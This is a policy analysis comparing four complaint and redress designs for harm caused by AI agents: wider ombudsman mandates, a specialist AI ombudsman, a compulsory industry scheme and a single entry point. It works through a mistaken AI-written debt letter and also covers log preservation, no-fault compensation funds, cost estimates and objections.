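| | Wider mandates for existing ombudsmen | Specialist AI ombudsman | Compulsory industry scheme | Single entry point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Sectors that already have an ombudsman | Any harm involving AI | Providers or deployers that must join | Any complaint, but it decides none |
| Can a third party complain? | Only if each office's rules change | Yes, if the law covers anyone affected | Only if the scheme's rules include them | Yes, but the next body may refuse the case |
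| Power over logs | Over organisations the office covers, but often not their software suppliers | Over every company involved, if the law allows | Over members, as a condition of membership | None, unless the law adds it |
| Remedy | Recommendation or binding award, depending on the office | Either | Binding award up to a limit | Whatever the next body can give |
| Funding | Existing budgets and levies | Taxes or a levy on AI companies | Levies and case fees | Taxes |
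| Likely failure | Gaps between sectors, and new work without new money | Arguments over whether AI was involved | Deployers and providers outside the scheme | Referrals that lead nowhere |

Widening the mandates of existing ombudsmen is the quickest option because the offices are already there. The European Ombudsman did not need a new law to ask the Commission for better records of AI use. But existing remits have gaps. Harris notes that groups such as Citizens Advice are seeing more complaints from people who sought financial advice from AI, many of which probably fall outside the Financial Ombudsman Service's remit.

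A body may also gain new powers without the money to use them. Ireland's Ombudsman for Children's Office is one of the bodies with new rights to documents under Article 77 of the AI Act. In its *OCO Submission Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the office asked lawmakers to provide explicitly for extra resources for these bodies.

An industry scheme could require either landlords or software companies to join. Software companies are fewer, easier to find and better able to fix the agent. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also complains that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm. Requiring software companies to join would return some of that liability to them.

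### The landlord's letter under each design

Suppose the letter gives the landlord's name and email address but does not mention AI. The woman wants her employer told that she owes nothing and her details deleted. She also wants some compensation. The software company deletes its logs after 30 days.

**Wider mandates.** The woman names the landlord in her complaint because his is the only name she has. Lawmakers would have to open England's planned landlord ombudsman to people whom a landlord pursues by mistake, much as the financial regulator let fraud victims complain about the receiving bank. If they do, she complains to the landlord first and then to the ombudsman. She learns about the agent when the ombudsman asks the landlord how he wrote the letter and he forwards the instruction he gave the agent, "recover the money".

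The ombudsman can demand the landlord's records, but it has no power over the software company, whose log has probably gone by then. The ombudsman can still establish that she was never his tenant. She could get an apology, compensation and a correction sent to her employer, which is most of what she wanted. The agent would keep making the same mistake for other landlords unless the company chose to fix it. If the agent had been chasing unpaid gym fees instead of rent, she might have had no ombudsman to complain to.

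**A specialist AI ombudsman.** Her difficulty comes at the start, because the office covers only harms involving AI and she does not know that AI was involved. The landlord might say that he wrote the letter himself. The office would have to accept complaints on reasonable suspicion and investigate whether AI was involved, or it would turn away the people who know least about what happened to them.

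This office can do the most once it has accepted the case. It asks the landlord which software he used, adds the company to the complaint, and demands the log, the agent's standing instructions and a list of other employers the agent has written to. It may discover that the agent never checks a date of birth. If the office can make binding decisions, the woman receives a correction and compensation, and the company has to explain how it will prevent a repeat. The landlord may ignore the office if it can only make recommendations.

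Under **a compulsory industry scheme**, providers would have to join, and every message their agents send to an outsider would have to name the provider, the scheme and a reference number. The woman would learn from the letter that an agent had written it, and could name the software company without knowing anything else about it. Few of the documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined offered outsiders such a reference number.

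The company has to produce the log because it agreed to when it joined the scheme. If it has deleted the log, the scheme can assume her account is right. She receives a binding award from a company that can probably pay it, and the company can try to recover the money from the landlord under their contract. This is her best result of the four, but it depends on the label. A landlord who built his own agent from an open-weight model would have no provider in the scheme and no reason to add a label.

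**A single entry point.** The woman fills in one form and does not have to know whether AI was involved or which law applies. She names the landlord and attaches the letter. Staff see that he has misused personal data and pass the case to the data protection regulator. The regulator can find out how he obtained her details and tell him to correct them, but it does not award compensation. It can tell the landlord that he has the wrong person without knowing that an agent was involved, so she may never find out either.

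This design requires the least effort from the complainant, but it can also provide the least help. It would work better if the entry point stayed responsible for each case until another body accepted it, and decided any case that no other body accepted. The entry point would then need most of the powers of a specialist ombudsman, but would use them for far fewer complaints.

### Saving the log

The software company deletes its logs after 30 days, so an ordinary complaints timetable is too slow under all four designs. The body would need to issue a preservation order on the day it receives a complaint.

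The body could borrow preservation orders from criminal law. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention provides for orders to preserve computer data for up to 90 days while investigators seek permission to see it, and countries can allow authorities to renew these orders. The company only has to stop deleting the data, so a mistaken order does fairly little harm. The body could therefore issue one on thin evidence, but it would need stronger evidence to demand to read an agent's log.

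In the example, the order would go first to the landlord and to the email service that sent the letter. Their answers would identify the software company, whose own answer might identify the company behind the model. Each company has its own deletion schedule, so staff would have to send each new order within hours of learning a company's name. This work is tedious, and software could do it well.

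### Pausing an agent

Stopping an agent affects people who have nothing to do with the complaint. The landlord's software may also handle repair requests for hundreds of tenants, and pausing it in January could leave somebody without heating. The body could reasonably order the agent to leave the woman alone, or to stop writing to employers, based on one good complaint. A full pause should require evidence of wider or more serious harm.

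Regulators are better suited than an ombudsman to order a full pause. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that EU authorities that find a breach of the AI Act can require a provider to withdraw a system or restrict access to it. They can also ask other companies to cut off the interfaces through which people reach it. In Australia, CHOICE wanted its AI Commissioner to have a power modelled on the financial regulator's power to temporarily ban a product that causes significant harm to consumers. Both routes are slower than a phone call from the ombudsman to the software company, so the ombudsman should probably call first.

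### Making providers name the deployer

A provider usually knows who pays for its agent, even when the victim does not. The law could require the provider to give the complaint body that customer's name within a few days, and the body could keep the name confidential unless the complainant needs it to get a remedy.

A duty of this kind needs a consequence for providers who claim not to know who deployed an agent. Under English law, if nobody names the driver of a car in a private car park, the parking company can usually pursue the vehicle's registered keeper instead. Similarly, a provider that could not name the deployer would have to answer the complaint itself. This would give providers a strong reason to check their customers' identities, but people with good reasons for privacy would have to identify themselves to more companies. It also would not help with agents that have no provider.

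### Putting similar complaints together

Splitting complaints between offices makes patterns harder to see. Suppose companies in five sectors use the same debt-collecting agent, and its victims send an average of three complaints a year. If one office receives them all, the Poisson calculation used earlier gives it an 80% chance of receiving at least two in a year. If the complaints are split evenly among five sector ombudsmen, the chance that at least one of them receives two or more is only 48%.

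A shared database would restore most of the advantage without merging the offices. Staff would record the provider, product, version and type of error for each complaint. The public collection of incidents that Ogunleye proposed could use these records with the names removed. The offices could then investigate one lead case and apply the result to the others, if the errors had the same cause.

An ombudsman should report patterns in complaints to regulators, as Australia's financial complaints authority must. Companies may disclose less to an ombudsman if a regulator could use their own evidence to fine them. As a compromise, the ombudsman could automatically share its finding and the product's name, and the regulator could use its own powers to request the agent's logs.

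### Complaints across borders

The landlord might be in Leeds, the software company in Texas and the model's developer in California. A British ombudsman could order the landlord to apologise but might struggle to get a log from either American company. Britain's agreement with the United States on direct access to electronic data covers only serious crime, so it would not help with a mistaken rent letter.

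Requiring companies to join an industry scheme would avoid some of these problems. A foreign company that wants British customers would have to join, appoint somebody in Britain to receive complaints and agree to produce its records. It may resist a foreign order, but it is less likely to break a promise that its access to the market depends on. Ombudsmen can also pass cases to each other. FIN-NET, a European network of financial complaint bodies, has directed people to the right office in another country since 2001. This works only if the other country has an office that accepts complaints from people abroad, and hardly any country has one for AI agents.

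### When nobody can find the deployer

Some deployers will remain unknown, so the body cannot issue orders against them, but a no-fault fund could still compensate their victims. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, suggests such funds for harm by AI agents. A claimant would have to show only that they suffered a kind of harm the fund covers, without proving that anyone was careless. Industry would pay for the fund, as it does for the American vaccine injury programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s.

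Another of Haykel's examples, the American oil spill fund, better fits cases where the deployer is unknown. It pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau is an even closer model. It compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers and gets its money from insurers. Careful drivers therefore pay for hit-and-run drivers through their premiums, and under a similar fund careful AI companies would pay for harm done by agents they had nothing to do with.

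Even under a no-fault scheme, the woman would have to show that an AI agent probably wrote the letter, which is hard when nobody can find the agent. Such claims are also easy to invent. The Motor Insurers' Bureau generally refuses to pay for property damage by an untraced vehicle unless somebody was also seriously injured. An AI fund might similarly begin with losses a third party can confirm, such as wages an employer withheld.

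Haykel raises three other problems. Nobody has the data to predict how many claims there will be or what they will cost. If joining is voluntary, the safest companies may stay out to avoid subsidising the rest. Companies may also spend less on safety if a common fund pays for their mistakes. Compulsory membership and higher contributions from companies with more claims would reduce the last two problems, but only experience can supply the missing data. He suggests starting with a pilot for one kind of harm, such as unauthorised payments by financial agents. That would be sensible, although it would at first mostly help the agents' users rather than strangers.

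Money would not repair the woman's reputation at work, but a signed statement from the ombudsman to her employer, confirming that she is not the debtor, could help. The ombudsman could issue it at almost no cost and without involving a deployer. It may be the most useful thing an ombudsman can do when it cannot find anyone to blame.

### What it might cost

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service spent £1,174 per case in 2025–26. At that rate, a body for AI agents that received 10,000 complaints a year, about as many as the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman considers after its initial checks, would cost £11.7 million a year.

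This estimate is probably too low, because the financial service resolves more than 220,000 complaints a year, many of them about familiar products, and its staff always know which firm to ask. PHSO's cost per investigation decision, very roughly £4,600, may be a better guide for cases where staff have to trace an agent. If one complaint in five cost that much, the total would be about £18.6 million.

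| Complaints a year | All at £1,174 | One in five at £4,600 | All at £4,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | £2.3 million | £3.7 million | £9.2 million |
| 10,000 | £11.7 million | £18.6 million | £46 million |
| 50,000 | £58.7 million | £93 million | £230 million |

The estimate depends more on the caseload than on the cost per case, and the caseload is mostly a guess. AI tools could increase it quickly, as they seem to have done at the European Ombudsman. The estimate also leaves out the cost of setting up the body and any compensation it pays. If a fund paid 500 victims of untraceable agents £1,270 each, which is PHSO's average, that would add about £635,000.

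A case fee of £680, the same as the financial ombudsman's, would raise at most £6.8 million from 10,000 complaints. A levy or taxes would have to cover the remaining £11.8 million of the middle estimate, or more if small deployers paid no fee.

### Objections

**It would duplicate existing regulators.** Another body could add to the confusion over where to complain, and this objection applies most strongly to a specialist office. The Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks the present arrangement leaves some people unable to get redress, and the landlord example supports this. That is a good reason to fill the gaps, but a weak reason to take bank complaints away from a financial ombudsman who already handles them.

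One objection is that the office would cost too much. The middle estimate is about £1,860 per complaint, which would often be more than the complainant received. The objection is strongest against an office that only settles individual cases and never gets a provider to correct the shared software.

**Some ombudsmen lack technical skill**, and hiring engineers away from AI companies is expensive. But the woman's case mostly requires comparing two dates of birth. For harder cases, several offices could share a technical team or pay outside testers. Skill also cannot replace missing records. In the Dutch scenario that de Troya and colleagues describe, even an outside group that obtained documents through a freedom of information request might not find enough evidence to sue.

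Small private deployers would often ignore the body's recommendations, so it should be able to make binding awards. An insurer, a provider or a fund should pay when the deployer cannot.

**The most serious objection is that the body would become a substitute for enforceable rights.** A government could set up a friendly complaints office, announce that it had dealt with harm from AI, and leave people with no better legal claims than before. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), in *Europe Is Looking to Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, call poor routes to redress a core weakness of the AI Act, and none of the proposed amendments they discuss would improve those routes. An ombudsman with no clear rules to apply may also find it harder to criticise a company.

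The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed its ombudsman alongside stronger legal rights, and a well-designed scheme can include both. Complainants could reject the ombudsman's decision and sue, as they can with the Financial Ombudsman Service. Lawmakers would also have to avoid giving AI companies immunity from lawsuits in return for joining. Haykel discusses a limited immunity that would block claims by a company's own customers but not by outsiders. The woman, who never agreed to anything, could then still sue, but that right would be of little use if she could not afford to exercise it.
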